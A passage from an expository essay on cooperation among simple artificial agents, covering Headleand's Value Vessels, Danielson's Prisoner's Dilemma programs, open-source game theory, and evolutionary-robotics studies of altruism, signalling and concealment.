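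The circuit only roughly matches the rules. A Value Vessel with positive welfare responds to any distressed neighbour within 5 units, even one it isn't blocking. How well it protects itself also depends on the light. Under the corrected welfare formula, a Vessel away from the lamps has a welfare equal to its charge minus 0.5, so the relay disconnects the sensor when the battery falls below half. In full-strength light, its welfare equals its charge and cannot fall below 0 unless something hits it. A Vessel that reached the brightest spot with a nearly empty battery could therefore drive off again to make way for a distressed neighbour.

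Even so, the Value Vessels survived better than any other class, with averages of 14.1, 14.2 and 14.8 out of 15. They drove to a lamp and charged, moved off when others needed the space, and later returned. One of Headleand's pictures shows eight Vessels acting as egoists around the lamp and seven that have recently left it.

Headleand also tried two other thresholds.

| Name in the thesis | Threshold | Charge needed to keep the sensor on, away from lamps | One lamp | Two lamps | Three lamps |
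|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist Bias | −0.3 | 20% | 13.2 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Value | 0 | 50% | 14.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| Altruistic Bias | +0.3 | 80% | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 |

The names of the two variants look reversed. According to the thesis, a Vessel is altruistic when its welfare is above the threshold. A threshold of −0.3 keeps the empathy sensor connected in more situations than a threshold of 0, so it should make a Vessel more altruistic. Either Headleand swapped the names or the program didn't use the threshold as described. Leaning towards altruism led to fewer deaths than leaning towards egoism if the stated rule is right, but to more if the names are right.

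Headleand concludes that having a switch mattered more than its exact threshold. That is fair when comparing these classes with the Altruism Vessel, which had only 4.9 survivors with one lamp. But the threshold looks more important if we count deaths. With three lamps, an average of 0.2 Value Vessels died, compared with 0.9 and 1.6 for the two variants.

Headleand thought the sudden change between very different behaviours still looked robotic. The thesis suggests blending the two behaviours instead, as Craig Reynolds did in Boids, a flocking simulation that continually adjusts the weights of three steering rules.

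### Other machines that switch

A Value Vessel switches between rules based only on its own welfare. At a welfare of 0.1, it gives way to a neighbour at −0.1, but at −0.1 it ignores a neighbour at −0.9. A machine can instead compare its own needs with its neighbour's, as Lucidarme, Simonin and Liégeois showed with two real robots in *Implementation and Evaluation of a Satisfaction/Altruism Based Architecture for Multi-Robot Systems*.

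The robots started at opposite ends of a closed corridor. Each had to explore its whole length, but they could not pass each other. Each robot's satisfaction fell while it was stuck. The first to become dissatisfied sent a signal, and the other, which was less dissatisfied, backed away until it reached the end of the corridor. With a wall behind it and a robot in front, its satisfaction then fell faster. It sent a stronger signal, and the first robot gave way. The robots kept swapping roles because the corridor had no exit, a problem the rule could not fix.

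*Go Big or Go Home* (Sanoubari, 2019) describes simulated robots that switch rules in response to messages from one another. Sanoubari wrote it for a university course and posted it in 2026. It simulates mobbing, in which prey animals gang up on a predator. Small two-wheeled robots share a floor 1 metre square with three boxes and a light that stands for the predator. They begin by turning away from the light, much like Vehicle 2a. A robot that detects strong light sends a call. Any robot that receives the call replies and starts driving at the light, and the caller also drives at the light once it gets a reply.

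Once a call has switched a robot out of fleeing, nothing can switch it back. Two robots with identical current readings can therefore behave differently if only one has received a call. This gives the robots a small amount of memory, so unlike the Value Vessel, they are not strictly reactive.

Sanoubari ran 60 one-minute simulations, using groups of three or ten robots and three call ranges. All the robots joined the mobbing in 27 runs, some did in another 27, and none did in six. The whole group mobbed in every run with unlimited range, in 35 per cent of runs when calls reached half a metre, and in none when they reached 10 centimetres. Average participation was 83 per cent in groups of ten and 63 per cent in groups of three. Sanoubari had expected participation to be lower in larger groups. It was probably higher because a robot in a larger group is more often within range of another.

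These figures measure success only as recruitment. The light cannot hurt the robots or be driven off, so joining carries no risk and has no effect on the light. Sanoubari points out that nine birds out of ten would probably deal with a predator better than three out of three, although only the smaller group would count as unanimous. In two runs, one robot mobbed the light alone, probably because its reply never reached the caller. Sanoubari acknowledges that no observers checked whether the behaviour looked like "fear", "aggression" or "logic".

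### Comparing the Vessels

The main classes of Vessel had the following average numbers of survivors out of 15.

| Agent class | What changed | One lamp | Two lamps | Three lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | seeks light | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Hedonism | adds reactions to bumps | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Utilitarianism | adds the empathy sensor | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Altruism | counts only others in distress | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
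| Value | disconnects the sensor when own welfare is negative | 14.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 |

Adding parts did not steadily improve survival. With one lamp, reactions to bumps saved an average of 2.8 Vessels and the empathy sensor saved another 1.5. The change to altruism then lowered the average number of survivors by 6.6, and the relay raised it by 9.2. The Altruism Vessel has more parts than the Egoism Vessel but did worse with any number of lamps. A part's effect on survival depended heavily on the parts already there, and the empathy sensor improved survival in one arrangement but drastically reduced it in another.

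For the later classes too, the thesis gives only averages, but the largest differences are too big to be plausibly due to chance. Even if the runs varied as much as possible, the gap between Egoism and Altruism with one lamp would be about three times its standard error, and the gap between Hedonism and Utilitarianism a little over twice. The gap of 0.6 between the two biased variants would be only slightly larger than its standard error, so it might be due to chance.

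Headleand concludes from the first four classes that a community is more likely to survive if its members value their neighbours, but not at their own expense. Headleand counts both the Hedonism and Utilitarianism Vessels as evidence. But a Hedonism Vessel has no information about its neighbours' welfare, so its success cannot come from valuing them. The Value Vessel is a better example, although it too ran only among other Value Vessels and never among egoists.

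The survival figures are also not an ethical ranking of the classes. The Altruism Vessels had the fewest survivors, yet an observer would be more likely to call their behaviour self-sacrificing than that of any other class.

### Whether sensing distress made the difference

The survival figures also do not show whether the Vessels needed to sense distress. Value Vessels charge, leave and come back. A Vessel with no empathy sensor could do the same if it left the lamp whenever its battery was full, wandered at random, and returned when its charge ran low. Headleand did not simulate such a Vessel, so we cannot tell how many of the 14.1 survivors survived because of the sensor and how many would have survived with any form of turn-taking.

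Real robots have taken turns in roughly this way. In *Sharing a Charging Station in Collective Robotics* (2003), Muñoz, Sempé and Drogoul put three robots in an L-shaped area of about 20 square metres with one charging station. Each robot went to charge when it had less than 7.5 minutes of power left, and wandered off for a while if it could not see the station, usually because another robot was in the way. The robots had no information about each other's batteries. They started with 5, 10 and 15 minutes of power and took turns for the full hour.

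Robots that all started with the same charge risked needing the station at the same time. Muñoz and colleagues therefore tried letting a robot charge whenever it happened to see the station and had less than 10 minutes of power left. In an hour-long run, all 19 of the robots' attempts to connect succeeded.

But their station was not very crowded. One minute of charging gave about five minutes of power, so each robot needed the station about a sixth of the time, and all three together needed it about half the time. Fifteen Vessels around one lamp may be a harder case, but it is hard to say by how much because the thesis does not give how fast they charge and lose power.

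A simulation of young rodents is a closer parallel, because its agents are modelled on Braitenberg's vehicles. In *A Self-Organising Model of Thermoregulatory Huddling* (2015), Glancy, Groß and colleagues simulated 12 pups as circles with temperature sensors around the edge. Warmth on one side sped up the motor on the other, so a pup turned towards heat. When every pup had a constant body temperature, the group broke up into small clusters. When the pups could exchange heat, they stayed in one large huddle even in warm surroundings, which real pups do not do.

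Glancy and colleagues then made each pup's response depend on how far its own temperature was from 37°C, so that it turned towards heat when cold and away when too warm. The huddle now broke up in warm surroundings, as it should. Unexpectedly, warm pups also kept moving out from the centre while cooler ones replaced them. This exchange was strongest when the surroundings were about 16°C.

The pups sense their neighbours' warmth by touch, but a pup leaves the centre because it is too warm itself, whether or not another pup is cold. Unlike the penguin model, this one does not need a program to survey the whole group and find the coldest animal. However, Glancy and colleagues had to start the pups close together, because scattered pups were unlikely to form a single huddle.

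These models show that rotation is possible without any response to others' need. The Vessels' empathy sensor may still be useful, though, and there is some evidence that signals can help. Simonin and Ferber compared their robots with otherwise identical ones that could not communicate, on a task of collecting material from mines and carrying it to a base. In a simulation with 100 robots and five mines, communication made the robots about 20 per cent faster, although the gain depended on factors such as the number of robots and their signal range. Some of the gain probably came from learning where the mines were, because robots at a productive mine called others to it.

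An experimenter could easily run a similar comparison on the Vessels by replacing each Value Vessel's empathy readings with readings recorded in an earlier run. Its motors would then receive about the same mixture of red and blue, but at times unrelated to its neighbours' welfare. If about 14 Vessels still survived with one lamp, the benefit would come from moving around. If many more died, the timing of the response to others' distress would matter. The experimenter could also restrict the Utilitarianism Vessel's sensor to the Vessel's own light, to test whether it outperforms the Hedonism Vessel because it drives faster when its own battery is low.

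## Cooperating only with those who cooperate

An Altruism Vessel makes way for any neighbour in distress, even one that would never make way in return. The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson had earlier designed machines whose help depends on how the other machine would behave. His book *Artificial Morality* (1992) uses much the same method as Headleand's thesis. Danielson started with very simple players, designed new ones to fix the faults of earlier ones, and had them play each other. The players are short Prolog programs, without bodies or sensors, that play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

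### The dilemma

The police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each gets a short sentence. If both confess, each gets a medium one. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets a long sentence. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994), a philosopher of law's discussion of Danielson's book, scores the outcomes from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst.

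| Own move | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns a suspect one point more than cooperating, whatever the other suspect does. But if both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by both cooperating. Any game has this structure if T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone.

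The philosopher David Gauthier pointed out that contracts have the same structure when nobody enforces them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that self-interested people would have reason to accept moral constraints. Danielson reviewed that book in *The Visible Hand of Morality* (1988) and then set out to test its central idea with programs. He changed the game to let each player read the other's program before moving. Each pair plays only once, so no player can cooperate in the hope of a later reward.

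### Four players

The main players differ in what they have to find out about the other player.

- An unconditional cooperator always cooperates and needs no information.
- An unconditional defector always defects and needs no information either.
- A conditional cooperator, Gauthier's proposal, cooperates if the other would cooperate in response, and otherwise defects. It has to work out how the other would respond to cooperation.
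- A reciprocal cooperator, Danielson's proposal, cooperates only if the other would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection. It has to work out both responses.

Any defector can exploit the unconditional cooperator. The unconditional defector avoids this but gets only 1 point when it meets another unconditional defector. The conditional cooperator avoids both problems. Danielson thought it was still flawed, because it cooperates with unconditional cooperators when it could safely take 3 points from them.

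Philipps sorts such rules into levels. Level zero has two, cooperate and defect. A level-one rule gives a response to each of those moves, so there are 2² = 4 of them. A level-two rule gives a response to each of the four level-one rules, so there are 2⁴ = 16, and level three has 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Gauthier's rule fits on level one, as "cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors". Danielson's rule needs level two because it treats two cooperating partners differently if one of them would have cooperated regardless.

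### A round robin

If one player of each kind meets each of the others once, the scores are as follows.

| Player | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | – | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | – | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | – | 2 | 5 |
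| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | – | 6 |

The reciprocal cooperator wins by one point, which it gets by exploiting the unconditional cooperator. It gains 1 point from this while the unconditional cooperator loses 2, so their combined score falls. Without the unconditional cooperator, the reciprocal and conditional cooperators would tie at 3 points and the defector would have 2. The defector also gets 3 of its 5 points from the unconditional cooperator.

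Danielson argues, roughly, that when players can read one another's programs, a player's disposition affects how others treat it. A player disposed to cooperate with suitable partners gets 2 points from them, while a defector gets 1. To get those 2 points, the player has to pass up the 3 it would get by defecting against a partner that cooperates. Danielson regards this self-restraint as the mark of morality. On this view, a designer who cared only about points would have reason to build a player with a moral constraint, and morality and rationality would coincide.

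The argument works only if players can read one another's dispositions and success in the game is related to morality. Treating the reciprocal cooperator as the moral ideal also means accepting that it is permissible to exploit trusting players.

### Whether players can read one another

Even programs with full access to each other's code can fail to reach a decision. If player A runs B's program to see what B would do, and B's program begins by running A's, neither ever finishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls such pairings "incoherent". It adds that Danielson wrote approximations of the conditional and reciprocal cooperators that cooperate with their own copies but cannot be coherently paired with every program.

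Philipps thinks two reciprocal cooperators have a deeper problem. Neither can safely commit itself first, since the other would exploit an unconditional commitment. He proposes that two players with the same rule cooperate by default when the rule does not settle what they should do. If each kind of player also met a copy of itself, the reciprocal cooperator would total 8 with this default and the conditional cooperator would total 7. If two reciprocal cooperators defected against each other instead, the two kinds would tie on 7.

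Computer scientists have since worked on this problem under the name open-source game theory. The simplest solution is a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect.

A sturdier program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this program cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both copies cooperate". Anyone can see from the code that if this statement had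 a short enough proof, both copies would find it and cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists, so both copies find it and cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results of this kind by computer. They note that the program cooperates with cooperative opponents and that nobody can exploit it, which makes it closer to Gauthier's player than to Danielson's.

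People cannot read one another this well. Gauthier allowed for this by treating them as "translucent", so that they sometimes misjudge each other. Suppose a share c of a population are conditional cooperators and the rest are defectors. Let m be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other, and e the chance that a defector fools one. With the payoffs above, a conditional cooperator expects 1 + cm − (1 − c)e points and a defector expects 1 + 2ce. The conditional cooperator does better when

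m/e > 1 + 1/c

Conditional cooperation is hardest to justify when conditional cooperators are rare. If they make up half the population, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as a defector fools them, and if they make up only a tenth, more than eleven times as often.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated players with only partial information about each other's programs. More transparency increased both how much cooperation could be stable and how much actually spread. Danielson's argument is therefore strongest for software whose code others can inspect, as long as the inspected code is the code that runs.

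Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If rational people all choose their dispositions at the same time, none of them can take the others' dispositions as given. This objection hardly affects Danielson's tournaments, where the players are rule-followers, but it makes the results harder to apply to people. People can also change their minds after others have read their intentions, which Danielson's programs cannot do because the program that others read also decides the move.

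### Whether winning has anything to do with morality

Danielson counts an agent as moral if it can solve social problems that amoral agents cannot. He admitted that this test assumes that rationality is valuable, and replied that every argument has to start somewhere. A critic can still object that a rule an agent adopts for its own benefit is prudent rather than moral, even if it requires restraint.

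The game of Chicken makes the difficulty clearer. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. The payoffs are the same as before except that the two lowest are swapped, so mutual defection, which is now a crash, scores 0 and swerving alone scores 1. Philipps describes a "bully" that defects against those who cooperate and cooperates with those who defect. Against an unconditional cooperator, the bully gets 3 and Gauthier's conditional cooperator gets 2. Against an unconditional defector, the bully gets 1 and the conditional cooperator gets 0. If high scores were evidence of morality, bullying would be moral in Chicken. Danielson himself insisted that Chicken was as important as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

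Philipps concludes that simulations can show which rules survive, but that people must judge the rules by moral ideas that do not come from the simulation. This seems right. The scores are still useful to a designer, because a considerate rule that always dies out is not much use, but they do not measure whether a rule is considerate.

### The "moral monster"

Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Philipps illustrates the complaint with two merchants. One always charges a fair price, while the other does so only for customers who bargain and overcharges the rest.

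Danielson replied that, within a population, conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, which gives defectors someone to exploit. Reciprocal cooperators exploit the unconditional cooperators and so leave defectors without victims. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in the fields to starve the foxes, an example he takes from Gauthier. He adds that a state following the same reasoning might expel asylum seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of a target. Philipps thinks the attempt to derive morality from rationality fails at this point.

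Danielson's reply also has a weakness on its own terms. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators, and everyone plays everyone, including their own kind. In each generation, a kind's share of the population is multiplied by its average score divided by the population's average score. The defectors fall below 5 per cent after 12 generations, when about 11 per cent of the population are still unconditional cooperators. If the population starts with reciprocal cooperators instead of conditional ones, the defectors fall below 5 per cent after seven generations, and by then the unconditional cooperators have almost died out. In this example, exploitation gets rid of the defectors sooner but isn't needed to get rid of them.

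Danielson's worry is more serious once the defectors are gone, because unconditional and conditional cooperators then score the same, and unconditional cooperators could become more common by chance. If they made up more than half the population, a new defector would outscore everyone. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by leaving defectors nobody to exploit.

*Rationality, Morality, and Exit* describes a gentler way to resist defectors. Its program for repeated games never defects, and leaves when its opponent does. The paper argues that morality and rationality are compatible if players can leave. Exploiting everyone who fails to bargain may also be inefficient. Philipps cites Max Weber's observation that American department stores succeeded partly because customers could trust their fixed prices and did not have to waste time haggling.

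Danielson was less optimistic about reciprocity in his later work. In *Competition among cooperators* (2002), he simulated competition among several kinds of reciprocal players. He found that reciprocity was necessary for the best cooperation but did not guarantee it. In some simulations, hierarchies formed because cooperators exploited other cooperators.

### Tit-for-tat

Players who meet repeatedly can reciprocate without reading each other's programs. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 entries, whose designers all knew the results of the first, and tit-for-tat won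 again. Danielson spent most of a weekend writing a program he was sure would beat tit-for-tat, but it didn't.

Tit-for-tat never scores more than its opponent in a match. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, it gets 9 points against an unconditional defector, which gets 12. But two tit-for-tat players get 20 each, while two defectors get only 10 each. In a group with two players of each kind, each tit-for-tat player totals 20 + 9 + 9 = 38 and each defector totals 10 + 12 + 12 = 34. If every match lasted only one round, tit-for-tat would behave like an unconditional cooperator and the defectors would win.

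Danielson did not count tit-for-tat as moral because it restrains itself only where restraint will benefit it later, whereas his own players restrain themselves even in a single encounter. Philipps finds this too strict, because reciprocity is one of the biological roots of morality. Tit-for-tat also never exploits unconditional cooperators, since it never defects first. In this respect it treats them better than Danielson's supposedly more moral player does.

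Tit-for-tat's reputation has declined since then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it came only 14th out of 50 in a mid-2000s tournament closely modelled on Axelrod's. It also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting. In a long game with even a small error rate, their average payoff approaches that of two players who move at random, which is 1.5 with the payoffs above. A more generous version sometimes forgives a defection. By the encyclopedia's formula, a player with these payoffs can safely forgive at most half of all defections.

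Other designs remember more. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, study players that react to an opponent's last n moves. They identify which of these players never defect first and make full cooperation the opponent's best policy. Such players can sustain cooperation even when the opponent has a longer memory. Cardoso and Pereira, in *The emergence of artificial autonomy*, describe players that estimate an opponent's intentions from its current signals and the trust built up in earlier rounds. This ability, along with some tolerance of error, made cooperation more likely to arise and last.

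### What reciprocity adds to a reactive machine

Reciprocity depends on how others behave, but the Vessels' empathy sensor measures their need. An Egoism Vessel among Value Vessels could keep its place at the lamp permanently, and the others would still make way for it whenever its battery ran low and its light turned red. A reciprocal Vessel would stop making way for it. To follow tit-for-tat, it would have to tell the other 14 Vessels apart and remember how each one last behaved. This would take only 14 bits of memory, but the Vessel would no longer be reactive. The empathy sensor could not supply the information because it averages all the neighbours together.

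Danielson's players need no memory, but they do need a model of the other player, even if it is just a copy of the other's program. Reactive agents lack both memory and such a model. A reciprocal cooperator needs the model because it has to work out what the other player would do in two situations, at least one of which will never happen.

A much simpler machine could sometimes produce the same moves. If each of the four players carried a light whose colour truthfully showed its kind, a reactive machine could play as a reciprocal cooperator by cooperating with two of the colours and defecting against the other two. It would score 6 in the round robin without working out anything about the others. But a defector whose light was one of the colours the machine cooperates with could exploit it every time.

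Recognising a place can also partly replace recognising a partner. Philipps describes large predatory fish that let small fish clean their teeth in one location but would eat the same fish anywhere else. The predator recognises the place, not the cleaner. A reactive machine with a suitable sensor could follow the same rule, but it would also spare a small fish that came to the right place and cleaned nothing.

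## Evolving or learning the behaviour

Headleand wired the Vessels' response to distress by hand, and Danielson wrote his players' rules himself. When machines like these help one another, it is partly because their designers built that behaviour in. A machine that starts with random wiring and comes to help others through selection or learning is better evidence of what simple parts can produce. Its designer still supplies something, such as a score to maximise, so to interpret such an experiment fairly, we have to separate what the designer put in from what appeared without being specified.

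### Headleand's proposal to breed Vessels

Headleand sketched an experiment of this kind in the thesis but did not run it. Every earlier change had gone into all the Vessels at once. A builder could instead make small changes to random individuals, using plug-in wires that are easy to cross or pull out, and variable resistors that set how strongly each sensor affects the motors. Mistakes in setting the resistors would add more variation. After a while, the builder would look for Vessels that behaved well and copy their wiring into the next ones. Headleand imagined that this might produce startling behaviour, such as "vengeance", in which a Vessel turns aggressively towards one that has bumped into it.

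Headleand likens this to pragmatic ethics, the view that societies improve their moral norms through inquiry, much as scientists improve hypotheses. The comparison fits the builder better than the Vessels, because the builder does the inquiring and judges which behaviour is desirable. A Vessel has no mechanism for testing norms or comparing them.

The outcome would also depend on how the builder chose which Vessels to copy. If the empathy sensor came loose on one Vessel in a population of Value Vessels, that Vessel would keep its place at the lamp, as an Egoism Vessel would, and a builder who copied the best-charged individuals would copy the fault. A builder who compared groups of identical Vessels and copied the group with the most survivors would choose the Value design over the others Headleand tried. Headleand's survival figures compare only groups, which favours helpful designs much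 more than comparing individuals does.

### What selection can build

Engineers have run experiments like this on robots since the early 1990s. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe the usual method. Each robot has a "genome", a string of numbers that sets the connection strengths in a small neural network linking its sensors to its wheels. The first genomes are random, so the first robots move about aimlessly. The experimenters score every robot, copy the genomes of the best with some mixing and random changes, and repeat this for hundreds of generations.

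In one example, a robot was tested for 150 cycles of sensing and moving, but its simulated battery lasted only 50. A black patch on the floor recharged it instantly. The score rewarded turning the wheels fast and staying away from the walls, but not recharging. After 200 generations, the best robots explored widely, returned to the patch with about 10 per cent of their charge left, and drove straight out again. The experimenters supplied the battery, a sensor for its level and a light above the patch, but did not write a rule for when to go back.

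### When altruism evolves

Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an individual's own reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. Selection might be expected to remove such behaviour. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that it can spread when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, meaning how much more alike they are genetically than two random members of the population.

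In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule with simulated robots. Eight robots, each 2 centimetres square, shared an arena half a metre across with eight food items, and scored points by pushing food to a white wall. Each robot had six sensors and a neural network with three hidden neurons and three outputs. Two outputs set the wheel speeds, and the third determined whether the robot kept the points for the food it delivered or gave them to the other seven. Each robot's genome had 33 genes, one for each connection in the network. The network had no memory, so the robots were reactive agents.

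Each population had 200 groups of eight, and the experimenters ran selection for 500 generations. They set c and b by changing how many points an item earned when a robot kept or shared it, and they set r by cloning. For example, suppose an item is worth 1 point to a robot that keeps it, and 2 points in total to the other seven if the robot shares it.

- In a group of seven clones and one outsider, r is about 0.75. On average, 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 of the shared points go to robots with the sharer's own genome. This is more than the 1 point it gives up, so sharing should spread.
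- In a group made up of three clones of one robot, three of another and two of a third, r is about 0.25. Only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points go to robots with the sharer's genome, so sharing should die out.

Waibel and colleagues tested every combination of five levels of relatedness (r) and five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b) 20 times. The random robots of the first generation shared about half of their food. By the end, robots shared most of it wherever r was greater than c/b and very little wherever r was smaller. Where the two were equal, sharing stayed around half on average but varied widely between populations, as expected if only chance affected it. Hamilton had derived his rule for genes with small effects, but it held here even though about two fifths of the single mutations that the experimenters tested changed a robot's foraging by more than 25 per cent.

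This is a strong test of when selection favours altruism, but weaker evidence that selection can invent a way of helping. The foraging evolved from scratch, but the designers had built sharing into the third output, and the program carried it out by reassigning points. Selection only had to determine whether sharing was used.

Floreano and Keller describe an earlier experiment that had no such switch. Each of ten robots could push small tokens alone but needed at least one other robot to push a large one. A small token earned 1 point for the robot that pushed it. A large one earned 1 point for every robot in the group but was harder to move, so a robot did better for itself by pushing small ones. Unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, while groups of clones mostly pushed large ones. The designers set the tokens, the points and how related the robots were, but they did not specify the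 joint pushing, which appeared in networks of fewer than 15 neurons.

The robots in Waibel and colleagues' experiment did not favour their relatives. They all looked alike and could not remember one another, so the points a robot shared went equally to its clones and to outsiders. Hamilton's rule explains why a kind of wiring becomes common, and it does not require any robot to calculate r, b or c.

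Selection can lead robots to avoid helping unrelated partners. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports on robots without memory that foraged in pairs. Those paired with clones evolved to help their partners. Those paired with random members of the population helped less often than they did by accident when the experimenters made the partner invisible. They had evolved to avoid helping, perhaps partly because collisions reduced their fitness.

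All the Altruism Vessels in a run had the same wiring, so in a contest between groups r would be 1, the value most favourable to altruism. Under Hamilton's rule, helping would then spread if b > c. The Altruism Vessels would probably still lose such a contest to the Egoism Vessels, which had more survivors with any number of lamps. Leaving the lamp seems to have harmed the group more than it helped.

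### The same process produces concealment

The Lausanne group also evolved robots that withhold information. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes an experiment in which groups of ten unrelated robots searched an arena 3 metres square for food. A food source and a poison source glowed the same red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath. It gained a point for each moment near food and lost one for each near poison. It could also flash a blue light visible to the others. Its eleven inputs connected directly to three outputs, two for movement and one for the light.

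At first the robots flashed at random. But as they became better at finding food and staying there, more of the flashing came from beside the food, so the blue light began to show where the food was. Robots then evolved to approach the light. This was bad for the ones already feeding, because only eight of the ten could fit around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away. The information in the light peaked at generation 16 and then fell steeply. After generation 52, the robots flashed much less near food than near poison.

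The robots as a group never completely stopped flashing near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never did it, but 11.2 per cent did it more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that once the light carried little information, other robots were less drawn to it. Flashing near food then put a robot at less of a disadvantage, so selection against it weakened.

Staying dark is concealment, which is milder than sending a false signal. *After 150 years of watching*, a review of research on animal behaviour, cites related experiments by Floreano's group in which deceptive strategies also emerged, and suggests that "functionally deceptive behaviour" can arise at low levels of complexity. The word "functionally" is important because such a robot gains when others go to the wrong place, but it has no representation of what they believe and so cannot intend to mislead them.

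According to Floreano and Keller, related robots in similar experiments evolved to signal the position of food to their own disadvantage, while unrelated ones never did when selection worked on individuals. The robots, their lights and the method of selection were much the same, and relatedness determined whether they shared the information or hid it. If the signalling is evidence that simple machines tend towards morality, the concealment is evidence against it.

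### A simulated society with a "moral sense"

Spronck and Berendsen (2009), in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, set out to test the theory that natural selection gave humans a moral sense. Their simulated agents lived on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and each followed five to seven rules, such as "if the closest agent is under 10 rounds old and my health is below 20, steal". An agent could wander, forage, steal or share. It lost 10 units of health each round and died at zero. It gained up to 20 units from a cell of food and 25 from a theft. An agent that shared gave away a quarter of its health. Children inherited a mixture of their parents' rules, with occasional mutations.

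Spronck and Berendsen defined a society's "moral sense" as the mix of actions its adults took in the last 5,000 of 20,000 rounds. They then added features they thought might encourage altruism.

| Version | Foraging | Stealing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agents | 53.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Weak children, instinct to feed them | 69.5% | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Weak children, no instinct, stealing removed | 82.1% | – | 15.5% |
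| Memory of how others behaved | 62.4% | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Reputation that can rise and fall | 62.3% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| One act of sharing earns a good name for life | 55.7% | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| One theft earns a bad name for life | 70.3% | 20.0% | 0.2% |

The extra features reduced stealing, but sharing almost never caught on. The only high rate of sharing, 15.5 per cent, came when Spronck and Berendsen made children too weak to survive alone, removed stealing, and started with a full grid of 900 agents. Just 20 of the 2,000 societies survived, and the figure is an average over those 20. Societies in which parents did not feed their children could not survive, so the high rate partly reflects which societies were left to measure. Hamilton's rule would also predict sharing with one's children. When an instinct outside the evolving rules fed the children instead, the evolved sharing almost disappeared.

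The 3.7 per cent average in the version with lifelong good names is less reliable, because the variation between runs was larger than the average. That version also had a lot of stealing, perhaps because an agent that had shared once could steal for the rest of its life and keep its good name.

The designers' choices explain much of the rest. A theft yielded more than a cell of food did, and nothing in the basic version punished it. Spronck and Berendsen conclude that ethical behaviour can evolve in a simple society "given the right circumstances", and that this makes an evolutionary origin for human morals more credible. They also admit that it evolved less readily than they had expected, and this finding seems safer to rely on.

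### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Selection changes a population over generations, whereas a learning agent changes its own behaviour as it gains experience. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to more reward, a number its designer defines. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, rewarded agents for keeping their own energy near a healthy level and asked what else it would take for them to share food.

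They modelled their simplest test on experiments with capuchin monkeys. Two agents each have high or low energy, and high energy falls to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Only one agent, the "possessor", can reach the food. At each step it either eats, which restores its own energy, or passes food, which restores its partner's. The trial ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

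A quantity called the drive, D, measures how far an agent is from its healthy state. It is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. The reward is proportional to the fall in D from one step to the next. In the coupled versions, the possessor's drive includes half of its partner's:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

If both agents are low, D is 3.00 + 1.50 = 4.50. Eating reduces D by about 2.95 and passing food reduces it by about 1.47, so eating gives the possessor the larger immediate gain. After it has eaten, its own drive can hardly fall further, but passing food still reduces D by 1.47. Without the coupling, passing food would never reduce D.

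Yoshida and Man compared four conditions.

| Condition | Can observe partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | yes | no | rarely passed food |
| Affective | no | yes | passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Full | yes | yes | passed food more selectively, when the partner was low |

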